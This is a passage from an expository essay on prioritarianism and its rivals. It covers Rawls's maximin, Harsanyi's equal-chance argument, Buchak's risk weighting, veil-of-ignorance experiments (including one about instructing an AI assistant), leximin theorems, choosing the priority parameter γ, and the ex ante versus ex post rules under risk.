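The argument is plausible for basic liberties and a decent minimum income, but it does not justify the difference principle. A society could protect the liberties, guarantee a social minimum and then maximise average utility. Its worst positions would be tolerable, so a cautious chooser would have no disaster to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Rawls later agreed that the maximin rule alone cannot justify the difference principle. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, had already called the standard of fairness and the rule for uncertain choices "two very different things".

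Rawls's main argument against this mixed society was reciprocity, the idea that the better off should not gain at the expense of the worse off. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, notes that this later defence measures everyone's gains relative to an equal division of income and wealth. Rawls also feared that the poorest people in the mixed society would feel left out and withdraw from public life. That is a prediction about how people would react, and a generous enough minimum might prevent this withdrawal.

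Another difficulty is that the difference principle seems to make a billion dollars for the better off depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. Rawls replied that such cases cannot arise in a society that already has equal liberties and fair opportunities, and that principles of justice need not hold in every possible world. This is a reasonable defence of a principle for institutions, but it does not defend maximin as a general ranking of outcomes, which would have to cover such cases too.

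### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi had used a veil of his own in the 1950s, before Rawls first wrote about it. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, accepted Rawls's thought experiment but rejected the cautious decision rule. Suppose someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, and would have to fly to Chicago to accept it. The worst that can happen in New York is the dull job, and the worst that can happen on the way to Chicago is a fatal crash. Under maximin the person must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. Anyone who always followed the rule could never cross a street. (Harsanyi also attacked the difference principle directly, with a case about scarce medicine.)

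Rawls could accept all of this, because the job-seeker knows roughly how safe flying is and people in the original position have no such evidence about their chances. Harsanyi replied that people's choices imply probabilities even if they decline to state them. If you can have either $100 if a certain candidate wins an election or $100 if that candidate loses, and you choose the first, you are acting as if the candidate's chance of winning is at least one half. Similarly, a person who follows maximin behind the veil acts as if they were almost certain to end up in the worst position, and Harsanyi saw no justification for that.

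He proposed instead that the chooser assume an equal chance of being each person in society. If there are n people with utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, the chooser's expected utility is

(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ,

which is simply the average. Someone who maximises expected utility will therefore prefer the society with the higher average, and when the number of people is fixed this is also the society with the higher total. (Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which does not need a veil, is a separate argument for a similar conclusion.)

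Harsanyi allowed that the equal chance could be read as a moral requirement to give everyone's interests the same weight. Rawls's complaint about missing evidence is much weaker on that reading, because the equal chance is not a forecast.

Rawls had another reason for hiding more information from the chooser than Harsanyi did. Harsanyi's chooser knows what everybody wants. In a segregated society, some people have racist preferences, which then count towards the average. But a utilitarian could exclude such preferences and average the rest, so this objection concerns what to count as well-being more than how to distribute it.

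### The Bernoulli premise

Harsanyi's argument needs one more assumption to reach a conclusion about average well-being. This assumption, the Bernoulli premise, is that a risky prospect is exactly as good for a person as the well-being it gives them on average. Suppose someone can choose between a coin toss that gives them a life at either level 1 or level 100 and a certain life at level 49. The toss gives them 50.5 on average, so the premise implies that it is better for them. Many people would still prefer the certain 49, and it is not obvious that they would be mistaken.

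Without the premise, the equal chance can lead to a different ranking of societies. Suppose a rational chooser facing risks values a life at level w at the square root of w. The coin toss between lives at levels 1 and 100 is then worth (1 + 10)/2, or 5.5, and the certain life at level 49 is worth 7. Behind the veil, this chooser ranks societies by the average square root of everyone's level. If the number of people is fixed, a prioritarian who uses the square root ranks societies the same way. Any other function that rises less and less steeply also gives a prioritarian ranking.

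Harsanyi defended using people's choices under risk to measure what they care about. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown how to construct a utility scale from someone's choices between gambles, so that the person always chooses the gamble with the highest average utility. Rawls objected that such a scale reflects people's attitudes to gambling, which he considered morally irrelevant. Harsanyi thought this was a misunderstanding. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, we can infer that they assign at least a thousand times as much utility to $1,000 as to $5. Harsanyi thought they gamble because they need the larger sum badly, and that how badly people need things matters morally.

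This explanation is sensible when the prizes are money, but it does not rule out caution about well-being itself, as when somebody prefers a guaranteed 49 to the coin toss. Harsanyi could say that the numbers in that example are wrong, because the person's choice shows that going from 1 to 49 is a bigger benefit than going from 49 to 100. The Bernoulli premise then becomes close to a definition of how we measure well-being. But if we can compare benefits in some other way, as Rawls assumed when he set out the utilitarian argument, the premise is a substantive claim that a reasonable person could reject.

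Prioritarians should hesitate before adopting this version of the argument. It gives extra weight to low levels of well-being because a self-interested chooser is cautious, whereas Parfit held that a benefit to someone worse off matters more morally even if it is no greater for the person who receives it. Choosers may also differ in how cautious they are, and it would be odd if the moral importance of helping the disabled child in Nagel's example depended on how willing they were to take risks. A prioritarian can accept the Bernoulli premise for individual lives, but must then deny that self-interested choice behind the veil determines which outcome is better.

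### Buchak's cautious chooser

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, keeps Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances but rejects his assumption that a rational person must maximise expected utility. On her theory, someone who knows how likely and how good each result is can still reasonably care more about the worse cases.

In Buchak's main example, Policy X puts 20% of people at utility 1, 50% at 4, 29% at 6 and 1% at 7. Policy Y puts everyone at 4. The average under X is 4.01, so Harsanyi's chooser narrowly prefers X. Buchak's chooser starts from the lowest level and adds each further benefit, weighted according to the proportion of people who receive it. In this example, the weight is the square of that proportion.

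- Everyone gets at least 1, with a weight of 1.
- 80% of people get 3 more, with a weight of 0.64.
- 30% get a further 2, with a weight of 0.09.
- 1% get one more again, with a weight of 0.0001.

The total is 1 + 1.92 + 0.18 + 0.0001, or about 3.1, so this chooser prefers Y. They would still prefer X to a society where everyone is at 3, whereas someone following maximin would choose the equal society.

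Since Buchak thinks many attitudes to risk are rational, she has to explain why the chooser should be cautious. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt a shoulder, and you cannot tell whether it is a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but mildly relieve a pulled muscle. You might risk heat on your own shoulder, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for somebody whose attitude to risk you do not know. In such cases, she argues, we should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. This is less cautious than maximin, because it is unreasonable to stay at home for ever to avoid a road accident. But Buchak accepts that there is no sharp line between reasonable and unreasonable caution, so we cannot work out exactly which weights to use from her argument.

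Her rule belongs to the rank-weighted family. We can compare it with the others on the outcomes A (1, 64, 81, 100), B (25, 49, 64, 81) and C (36, 36, 49, 49), again using squared proportions.

| What the chooser maximises | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level | **61.5** | 54.75 | 42.5 |
| Average square root | 7 | **7.25** | 6.5 |
| Buchak's weighted total | 41.9 | **43.3** | 39.3 |
| Lowest level | 1 | 25 | **36** |

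Buchak's chooser and the square-root chooser agree here, but for different reasons. *Relative Priority* argues that a person's interests have extra weight because that person is worse off than others, without supposing that inequality is bad in itself. Like every rank-weighted rule, this view violates separability. B narrowly beats A in the table, but if the two people who have 64 and 81 in both outcomes had 200 each instead, A would win by about 81.7 to 76.3. The person who falls from 100 to 49 would then be second from the bottom in both outcomes, so that loss would count about 1.8 times as much.

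Other critics dispute the inference from the veil to the rule. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that Buchak's method, when applied to uncertain prospects, recommends some choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational individuals and others that are guaranteed to produce a worse distribution. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, points out that people commonly dislike gambles with unknown odds, and shows that a chooser with this attitude would support a form of egalitarianism. It seems that the veil can be used to support almost any rule if we give the chooser the right attitude to uncertainty.

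### What people choose in experiments

Rawls and Harsanyi predicted what rational people would choose, and several researchers have tested what real people choose when they don't know which position they will occupy. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups choose a principle for distributing income. Most groups rejected maximin in favour of a guaranteed minimum combined with a high average, which is close to the mixed society that Rawls found hard to argue against.

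In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) gave people a choice about an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 participants online and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant harvested trees for a small bonus in a group of four, whose fields ranged from sparse to dense. The other three players were computer programs, which the researchers usually presented as people.

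The participant then instructed the assistant either to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had dense fields, or to collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and the rest found out afterwards.

| Study | Recruited | What was different | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
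| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time video game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Instructions labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

The odds ratio is the odds that people behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged, divided by the same odds for people who knew their field. In the larger repeat, the odds were 2.6 times as high behind the veil.

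Most participants behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged, although the other instruction would have earned them more on average. This counts against Harsanyi's prediction. The harvesting bonus was at most £1.50 in the basic version, so participants can hardly have chosen this way because the last pennies would do them much less good than the first. The choice also does not fit Rawls's reasoning very well, since nobody in a tree-harvesting game faces an intolerable result.

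Weidinger and colleagues think that fairness explains the choice. In the basic version of the experiment, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5%. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and people who have just decided to help the disadvantaged will naturally call that fair. Even when participants knew that the disadvantaged players were bots, which don't benefit from fair treatment, they chose to help them more often behind the veil than without it. Perhaps they were following a habit, or responding to the word "disadvantaged". When the researchers removed the descriptions and showed only charts, the veil had no significant effect, although a study of that size could easily miss a modest one.

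An experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues also describe, provides better evidence for fairness. Behind the veil, her participants gave more priority to the worst-off position when their choice affected other people than when it affected only themselves. Their caution about their own outcome should be the same in both cases. Cooper and colleagues found a similar difference between their participants' choices for society and their choices about their own medical treatment.

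Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people stood by their decisions. After the harvest, they put participants in a new position and asked which instruction they would choose for another, hypothetical round. In the larger repeat, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and now stood to lose by it, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil made the same choice again, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and now stood to lose by it, the corresponding figures were 29% and 33%.

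The paper calls the instruction to help the disadvantaged "prioritarian", but participants' choice of it is not evidence for prioritarianism in particular. They had only two instructions to choose from, so followers of maximin, prioritarians, sufficientists and people who wanted a guaranteed floor might all have chosen it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's results suggest that some participants would have preferred a floor, and Weidinger and colleagues recommend offering such hybrids in future studies.

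### What could a choice behind the veil justify?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody, because only actual agreements create obligations. Rawls did not claim otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original position is meant to help us work out what follows from convictions we already hold, such as that race and class should not determine anyone's rights. The justification then depends on those convictions and on whether Rawls has built the right ones into the original position, not on the imagined agreement itself.

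The same is true of real people in an experiment. If most of them choose to help the worst-off, their choice is evidence of their values, but a majority can be wrong about which outcome is better. Weidinger and colleagues accept that their findings cannot settle the moral question. They propose the veil as a fair procedure for choosing the principles that AI systems follow, partly because people tend to stand by what they chose behind it. Such a procedure can be a good way for people who disagree to reach a decision, even if it doesn't show that the decision is correct.

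A deeper problem is that a choice behind the veil concerns one person's prospects, while a society contains many people. Someone who accepts a one-in-four chance of level 1 in return for a good chance at 64, 81 or 100 may be making a worthwhile bet. But when the veil lifts, the person at level 1 gets nothing from the success of the other three, and never agreed to the bet. Rawls similarly complained that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons. Buchak says her view avoids this complaint, but Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that her defence relies on an untenable version of the equal-chance assumption.

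To take account of the person at the bottom, Rawls required people in the original position to choose only principles they could sincerely support wherever they ended up. He thought few people could willingly accept poor prospects so that others who were already better off could have more. Harsanyi objected that if an ancestor had voted to give undue priority to the worst-off, any of the others could complain, especially someone who had lost a life-saving drug as a result. Both complaints are reasonable, and to decide between them we have to compare what each person stands to lose and how badly off each would be, just as we would without a veil.

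## How much extra weight should the worst-off get?

Utilitarians give no extra weight to the worst-off. Leximin, which compares the worst-off people first and considers the next worst-off only to break ties, gives them absolute priority. Prioritarians can choose any weight in between, and in the Atkinson family they increase it by raising the priority parameter γ.

### Absolute priority

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates absolute priority with a man called Darsh. He and a group of other people have a serious chronic illness, but Darsh also gets tension headaches, so he is slightly worse off. A pill could either keep his headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone in the group of the illness. Under leximin, Darsh should benefit, whether the group has one member or a million.

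The gap between Darsh and the others can be as small as we like, and each of them would gain far more than he would. A defender of leximin might still say that Darsh has the strongest claim because nobody else is as badly off, but to accept this we would have to believe that the amount at stake matters only between people at exactly the same level.

Harsanyi used a similar case against Rawls's difference principle. A doctor has one dose of antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi thought the difference principle implies treating the cancer patient, while common sense favours treating the otherwise healthy patient, who would gain much more.

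This case needs an extra assumption if levels measure whole lives. Suppose each year of life is worth one unit and both patients are at level 40. Whoever goes untreated stays at 40, so the lowest level is the same either way, and leximin favours treating the otherwise healthy patient, who would reach 80. The objection works if the cancer patient's life has gone slightly worse so far. If that patient is at 39, treating them gives (39.5, 40) and treating the other patient gives (39, 80), and leximin ranks the first outcome higher. A prioritarian using the Atkinson formula would choose the second unless γ were about 39 or more.

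Rawls defended this kind of priority by appealing to Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi replied that refusing someone a medicine they had no prior right to does not use them as a means, and that even if it did, refusing the other patient a much larger benefit would be a worse violation. This reply seems right, although Rawls could again answer that the difference principle is meant only for a society's basic institutions.

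### Finite weights

Suppose a policy would raise some people from level 100 to 110 but lower one person from level 10 to 9. How many people must benefit for the policy to be worthwhile?

At γ = 2, the Atkinson score of a life at level w is −1/w. The fall from 10 to 9 therefore lowers the total score by 1/9 − 1/10, or about 0.0111, and each rise from 100 to 110 adds 1/100 − 1/110, or about 0.0009. It takes at least thirteen rises to outweigh the fall.

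| Priority parameter | People who must gain |
|---|---|
| γ = 0 (utilitarianism) | 1 |
| γ = 1 | 2 |
| γ = 2 | 13 |
| γ = 3 | 136 |
| γ = 5 | about 16,500 |
| γ = 10 | about 2.7 billion |
| Leximin | no number is enough |

Small changes in γ make a large difference. Many people would find 2 or 13 reasonable and 2.7 billion absurd, so for practical purposes a prioritarian with a high γ faces much the same objection as a follower of leximin. Even with γ = 2, raising one person from 100 to any higher level adds less than 0.01 to the score, so no benefit to that one person could make up for the other person's loss of one unit.

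Some critics make the opposite complaint, that prioritarianism protects the worst-off too little. Suppose the person at level 10 would fall to 1, and each of the others would rise from 100 to 101. A utilitarian accepts this once ten people gain. A prioritarian accepts it once 9,091 people gain if γ = 2, and once about 2.6 billion gain if γ = 5. For any finite γ, some number of people is enough, so a life could be ruined to give tiny benefits to people who are already doing very well.

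Avoiding both complaints is difficult. Suppose that preventing a severe loss to one person always matters less than preventing a slightly smaller loss to enough people who are slightly better off. The same principle applies to each of those people's losses, and so on. If "better than" is transitive, it eventually follows that trivial benefits to an enormous number of well-off people matter more than preventing the severe loss. Anyone who accepts transitivity but rejects this conclusion has to say that, at some step, no number of slightly smaller losses can outweigh the larger one.

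### Would a threshold help?

Sufficientists can put that step at a level of well-being that counts as enough. If the threshold is 50, no number of people rising from 100 to 101 can justify letting someone fall from 10 to 1.

But the threshold also brings back the problem with leximin. If one person would fall from 49.9 to 49.8 and a billion others would rise from 50 to 100, a sufficientist must prevent the fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection with a threshold at the point where basic needs are met. Someone just below that point takes absolute priority over any number of people just above it, although their lives are nearly the same.

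The threshold also doesn't fully protect the worst-off, because sufficientists still add up weighted gains among people below it. With a threshold of 50 and γ = 2, letting one person fall from 10 to 1 is an improvement if it raises 2,206 people from 49 to 50. A second, lower threshold would prevent this but would create another sudden jump.

Sufficientists do not care how well-being is distributed above the threshold. The philosopher Roger Crisp sets the threshold at the level above which we no longer feel compassion, arguing that we feel it for the poor but not for the rich when we compare them with the super-rich. Holtug replies with a case in which well-being is proportional to length of life and a life of 100 years counts as enough. If half of a population lives for 300 years and half for 100, a sufficientist sees no improvement in everyone living for 200 years instead. Many people would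 see one, and would want to share out a life-extending drug equally.

Using prioritarian weights on both sides of the threshold answers Holtug's objection, but the sudden jump remains. A better remedy may be a transformation function that is very steep at low levels and flatter higher up. It would strongly protect people in severe need and give almost the same weight to two people just either side of an arbitrary line. Enough small gains could still outweigh a severe loss, so this only reduces the second complaint.

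### Choosing γ

Parfit thought that we "must simply use our judgement" to decide how large a benefit to the better off must be. One way to turn such judgements into a value of γ is to ask how much well-being could leak from a bucket carried from a better-off person to a worse-off one before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) notes that Atkinson used this leaky-bucket thought experiment to explain the parameter.

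For a small transfer from someone at level h to someone at level l to be worthwhile, at least a share (l/h)^γ of it must arrive. Someone who would accept a loss of at most three quarters in a transfer from level 100 to level 25 therefore has a γ of 1. By the same formula, anyone who would give the ice cream to Dolores rather than Felicity in Arneson's example needs a γ of at least about 0.43.

However, judgements about different cases can conflict. Suppose two people are at level 100, and we can lower one to 99.05 while raising the other to 101. Refusing may seem reasonable, since the total would rise by only 0.05. But an Atkinson prioritarian who refuses must have a γ of about 5.3 or more. *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution* (Nebel and Stefánsson, 2021) proves that they must therefore also prefer a population with everyone at 100 to one with half at 80 and half at any level,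 however high.

A prioritarian can avoid this by accepting the small change, as anyone with a γ of 1 or 2 would. Nebel and Stefánsson find this uncomfortable, but it seems the right response. Over such a short distance the transformation function is almost straight, so prioritarianism gives nearly the same results as utilitarianism. If we still want to keep the two people level, that may be because we care about equality between them, which prioritarians don't claim to capture. Rank-weighted rules, which depend on relative position, also face calibration problems.

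Surveys give a very wide range of answers. In *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, Jukka Pirttilä and Roope Uusitalo asked a representative sample of Finns about a tax on people with more than €3,300 a month to help those with less than €800. Some respondents were told that only €25 of every €100 would reach the poorer group, and others were given different amounts. A majority rejected the tax even when about half the money would get through, which corresponds to an inequality-aversion parameter of 0.5. But when the same people chose between two wage distributions, one more equal and the other with a higher average, their answers implied a median parameter above 3.

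In *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) report similar gaps between the two methods in other studies. People may prefer whichever distribution a question presents as the starting point. They may also doubt that governments will spend taxes well, or think that people who work hard deserve to keep what they earn. We can't infer from these attitudes how much priority a person should get because of their level of well-being.

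The Finnish questions were also about income, and aversion to income inequality is not the same as γ. Suppose a person's well-being is the square root of their income. A utilitarian who adds up well-being then has an income parameter of ½, only because money does more good for the poor. In general, the income parameter is (1 + γ)/2. On this assumption, the leaky-bucket answers imply that the typical Finn gives the worse off no priority, while the choices between wage distributions imply a γ above 5.

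Estimates from health surveys can be even higher. Schokkaert and Tarroux cite estimates between 1 and 10 from studies of pure health inequality, and an estimate of 29 from a study by Paul Dolan and Aki Tsuchiya. If we apply 29 to lifespans, a small gain for people who live to 60 counts about 87 times as much as the same gain for people who live to 70. But Dolan and Tsuchiya asked about differences in health between richer and poorer groups, so respondents may have wanted to compensate people for poverty as well as for bad health.

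Many respondents also reject principles that every prioritarian accepts. Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell asked 620 students to compare the income lists (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) and (1, 5, 6, 10, 13), in which one unit moves from the third person to the second. The Pigou-Dalton principle favours the second list. Only 47% of answers to such numerical questions agreed with the principle, and only 33% of students endorsed it when they read it in words. Perhaps they noticed that the transfer leaves the poorest person further behind the next poorest. If so, they were judging the transfer by its effect on someone whose income did not change, which violates separability. *Does the Gini index represent* (2024) reports a web experiment in which a rule based on the Gini index, a rank-weighted measure of inequality, fitted the median person's preferences almost perfectly. We cannot infer the right γ from the answers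 of people who are not using a prioritarian rule.

Applied researchers have to choose a value anyway. In their introduction to *Prioritarianism in Practice*, a collection of studies on taxation, health, climate change and other policy areas, Adler and Norheim (2022) regard it as an advantage that users can set whatever degree of priority they judge reasonable, from almost none to almost absolute. According to *The atlas of inequality aversion*, analysts of income distributions usually assume an arbitrary value and apply it to every country and year.

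Some health authorities give priority to the worse off without setting a numerical weight. Norway and the Netherlands have compared how ill the recipients of a new treatment are with the rest of the population, and then judged severity. In 2014, a World Health Organization advisory group recommended priority to the worse off as one of three criteria for choosing which services to fund, alongside cost-effectiveness and protection from financial risk. Leaving out a numerical weight avoids false precision, but makes it harder to check whether two decisions are consistent.

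A sensible compromise is to calculate the ranking for a range of γ values. In the earlier example, outcome B came first for every γ between about 0.4 and 2.9, so people who disagree about γ within that range can still agree on B. When a ranking changes within the plausible range, researchers should say so, because the result then depends on the choice of γ.

### What has to be measured?

To apply any of these weights, we need to compare people's well-being. Leximin requires only comparisons of levels. If we replace every number in A (1, 64, 81, 100), B (25, 49, 64, 81) and C (36, 36, 49, 49) with its square root, leximin still ranks C first, then B, then A. The utilitarian ranking changes, because B now has the highest sum.

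Utilitarians need to compare people's gains and losses, but not their levels of well-being. If we add 100 to one person's well-being number in every outcome, that person may no longer be the worst off, but the outcomes still rank the same by total. Prioritarians need both comparisons, because they have to know how badly off someone is and how much that person would gain.

The Atkinson rules also need a zero point, and how much priority a given γ gives the worse-off depends on where that zero lies. At γ = 2, a small gain to someone at level 25 counts sixteen times as much as the same gain to someone at level 100. If the zero is moved so that these levels become 125 and 200, the gain to the worse-off person counts only about 2.6 times as much.

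In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) thought that leximin's apparent practical advantage of needing less information was illusory once we allow any comparisons between people. Leximin also requires great precision. If we have slightly overestimated how bad Darsh's headaches are, and someone else in the group is worse off, then under leximin the pill should cure the group instead. A small error of this kind hardly affects a prioritarian score.

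### The theorems that lead to leximin

Leximin has more behind it than a strong sympathy for the worst-off. Economists have derived it from principles that can look quite modest.

One of these principles, now known as Hammond equity after the economist Peter Hammond, concerns choices that affect only two people. If one of them is worse off than the other in both outcomes, and their interests conflict, the better outcome is the one that is better for the worse-off person. Moving from (10, 1000) to (10.01, 11) therefore counts as an improvement. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove, using an argument they credit to Hammond, that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies this principle along with strong Pareto and anonymity. (They assume throughout that the ranking is transitive, and that only people's levels in two outcomes matter when we compare them.)

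In the earlier example, suppose the policy would lower one person from 10 to 9 and raise 1,000 others from 100 to 110.

1. Start with the policy in place. Raise the first person by 0.0009 and lower one of the others from 110 to 99. By Hammond equity, this is an improvement.
2. Do the same with each of the others in turn. After 1,000 improvements, the first person is at 9.9 and everyone else is at 99.
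3. Now abandon the policy. The first person has 10 and the others have 100, so everyone is better off, and by strong Pareto this is a further improvement.

It follows that we should give up the policy. The same argument works with a million others if we use smaller steps, so a principle about two people commits us to sacrificing the interests of any number. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proved more generally that, under certain conditions, a standard of equity for conflicts between two people must extend to all social choices.

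A critic should reject Hammond equity, which already ignores the size of gains and losses when only two people are involved. D'Aspremont and Gevers call it "extremist". Pigou-Dalton is much weaker, because it covers only transfers in which the worse-off person gains as much as the better-off person loses.

They also derive leximin without Hammond equity, by assuming strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and that the ranking uses only comparisons of levels. This derivation also needs "minimal equity", which excludes only leximin's mirror image, the rule that gives absolute priority to the best-off.

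Leximin follows mainly from the restriction to levels. Suppose again that a choice affects two people, and the worse-off person would gain while the better-off person would lose but stay ahead. If we know only the order of their levels, we cannot tell whether the gain is tiny and the loss huge, or the reverse. We must therefore treat all such cases alike, and favour either the worse-off person every time or the better-off person every time. Minimal equity rules out always favouring the better-off person, which leaves Hammond equity and so leximin.

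A critic should reject the restriction to levels here, because we know something about the size of gains and losses. For example, we know that curing a serious illness is a bigger benefit than preventing a slightly worse headache. If we knew nothing of this kind, leximin might be the best we could do. D'Aspremont and Gevers also show that if we allow comparisons of gains and losses but not of levels, strong Pareto and anonymity lead to utilitarianism. Each theorem therefore excludes information that prioritarians think is relevant. To use both kinds of information, prioritarians have to defend a particular scale of well-being.

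## Does extra weight for the worst-off still work when outcomes are uncertain?

A doctor choosing a treatment rarely knows how well off the patient will end up, so the doctor is choosing between prospects. A prospect is the set of outcomes an option might lead to, with the chance of each. Utilitarians usually rank prospects by the total well-being they yield on average. Prioritarians must also decide whether to apply the transformation function g before or after they average, because the two methods give different answers.

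### Three rules for risk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two options for Carlie and Dave. In the gamble, a fair coin decides which of them gets 80 and which gets 20. In the safe option, both get 50. Suppose g is the square root.

Ex post prioritarianism weights the levels people may end up with, then averages the results by probability. The gamble scores √80 + √20, or about 13.42, whichever way the coin lands. The safe option scores √50 + √50, or about 14.14, so it is better on this view.

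Ex ante prioritarianism averages each person's possible outcomes first, then applies the weights. Carlie and Dave each average 50 under either option, so both options score 14.14 and count as equally good.

A third rule is "expected equally distributed equivalent prioritarianism", or the "equal-equivalent rule" for short. It replaces each possible outcome with the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages those levels, weighted by probability. For 80 and 20 the equivalent level is 45, since √45 + √45 and √80 + √20 both come to about 13.42. The gamble therefore scores 45 and the safe option 50.

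### Why prioritarians have to give something up

Two principles for ranking prospects look hard to deny. State dominance holds that if one prospect would lead to a better outcome than another however things turn out, it is the better prospect. Ex ante Pareto holds that if two prospects are equally good for each person, they are equally good, and that if one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better. Assume for now the Bernoulli premise, that a prospect is as good for a person as the well-being it gives them on average. No prioritarian can then accept both principles:

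1. By the Pigou-Dalton principle, 50 each is a better outcome than 80 for one person and 20 for the other.
2. The safe option therefore has the better outcome whichever way the coin lands, so by state dominance it is the better prospect.
3. But Carlie and Dave can each expect 50 from either option, so by ex ante Pareto the two prospects are equally good.

The conflict is sharper if the safe option gives each person only 49. With square roots, the safe option still has the better outcome whichever way the coin lands, as it would for any amount above 45 each. But the gamble now gives both people more on average. A different g would need a different figure, but a small enough reduction in the safe amount always produces the same result.

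| Rule | State dominance | Ex ante Pareto | Prospect separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post prioritarianism | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ex ante prioritarianism | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equal-equivalent rule | Yes | No | No |
| Utilitarianism (average total) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Prospect separability is the principle that which prospect is better does not depend on people whom the choice is certain not to affect. Utilitarians can accept all three principles because they reject step 1. For them, 80 and 20 is exactly as good as 50 and 50.

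### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi proved a more general result in 1955 from three premises. The first is that how good prospects are for each person conforms to expected utility theory, which means that we can assign numbers (utilities) to outcomes so that a better prospect always has a higher average. The second is that how good prospects are overall also conforms to the theory. The third is ex ante Pareto. Together, these premises imply that the overall value of an outcome is a weighted sum of people's utilities. If it makes no difference who is who, the weights are equal, and if the Bernoulli premise is true, the utilities measure well-being. With both of these assumptions added, the result is utilitarianism.

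Given anonymity and the Bernoulli premise, the proof is short. Any outcome (a, b) is as good as (b, a), so a coin toss between them is as good as (a, b). The toss gives each person (a + b)/2 on average, so by ex ante Pareto it is also as good as giving each of them (a + b)/2 for certain. Every outcome is therefore as good as an equal division of the same total, so only the total can affect how good an outcome is. The proof extends to larger groups by replacing the coin toss with a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance of every position.

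This seems the strongest argument for utilitarianism. It doesn't require treating a self-interested choice behind a veil of ignorance as a moral test. None of its premises mentions totals, and ex ante Pareto applies only where people's expected interests do not conflict, so the argument does not openly assume how to trade one person's loss against another's gain. The philosopher John Broome later reformulated the theorem, and Rabinowicz (2001), in *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty*, describes the assumptions of Broome's version as "seemingly mild".

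### Accepting the trade-off

Prioritarians can answer that any view that gives weight to distribution faces this conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that every ranking that satisfies Pigou-Dalton faces it, and that utilitarians avoid it only by rejecting Pigou-Dalton. This reply is fair, but it doesn't settle which principle to give up.

Parfit would give up ex ante Pareto. Suppose that one of two strangers, Tom and Ted, is at level 10 and the other is at 80, and each is equally likely to be the one at 10. We can give ten units to whoever is worse off or eleven to whoever is better off. Giving the eleven units is better in expectation for both, by 50.5 to 50, but it would actually be worse for whoever is at level 10. If we knew who that was, we would have a stronger reason to help him, and not knowing does not seem to be a reason to choose differently.

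The argument is convincing, but it only applies when somebody loses. Greaves (2016), in *Primitivist prioritarianism*, observes that egalitarians can defend some violations of ex ante Pareto by pointing to the inequality a gamble would create. Prioritarians are not entitled to that defence. Even if they were, it would not cover all their violations, because some occur where everyone is certain to be equally well off, or where only one person is involved.

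### One person with two possible futures

*Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (Otsuka and Voorhoeve 2009) bases an influential objection to prioritarianism on cases involving only one person. In the encyclopedia's version, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, each equally likely, and needs treatment before anyone knows which.

| Treatment for | Level if severe | Level if slight | Average level | Average square root |
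|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | **2.323** |
| Slight impairment | 2 | 10 | **6** | 2.288 |

An ex post prioritarian who uses the square root must treat the severe impairment, even though the other treatment gives Anandi more well-being on average and the choice affects nobody else. In *Equality versus Priority*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that someone who chose the treatment with the higher average could justify that choice to her whatever the outcome, because they had weighed her own possible gains against her own possible losses.

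Suppose that Bernard will certainly develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one, and we can treat only one of them. Treating Bernard leaves him at 4 and Chimwala at 7, while treating Chimwala leaves Bernard at 2 and Chimwala at 10. These are the same numbers as before, so an ex post prioritarian must treat Bernard if and only if they would treat Anandi for the severe impairment. But if we treat Chimwala, Bernard loses so that someone else can gain, and we cannot tell him that he had a chance of benefiting. Otsuka and Voorhoeve therefore accuse prioritarians of applying to one person a principle that suits a society of people with conflicting interests, which is the reverse of Rawls's objection that utilitarians apply to a whole society a principle that suits one person. In Otsuka and Voorhoeve's view, prioritarians ignore both the unity of a single life and the separateness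 of persons.

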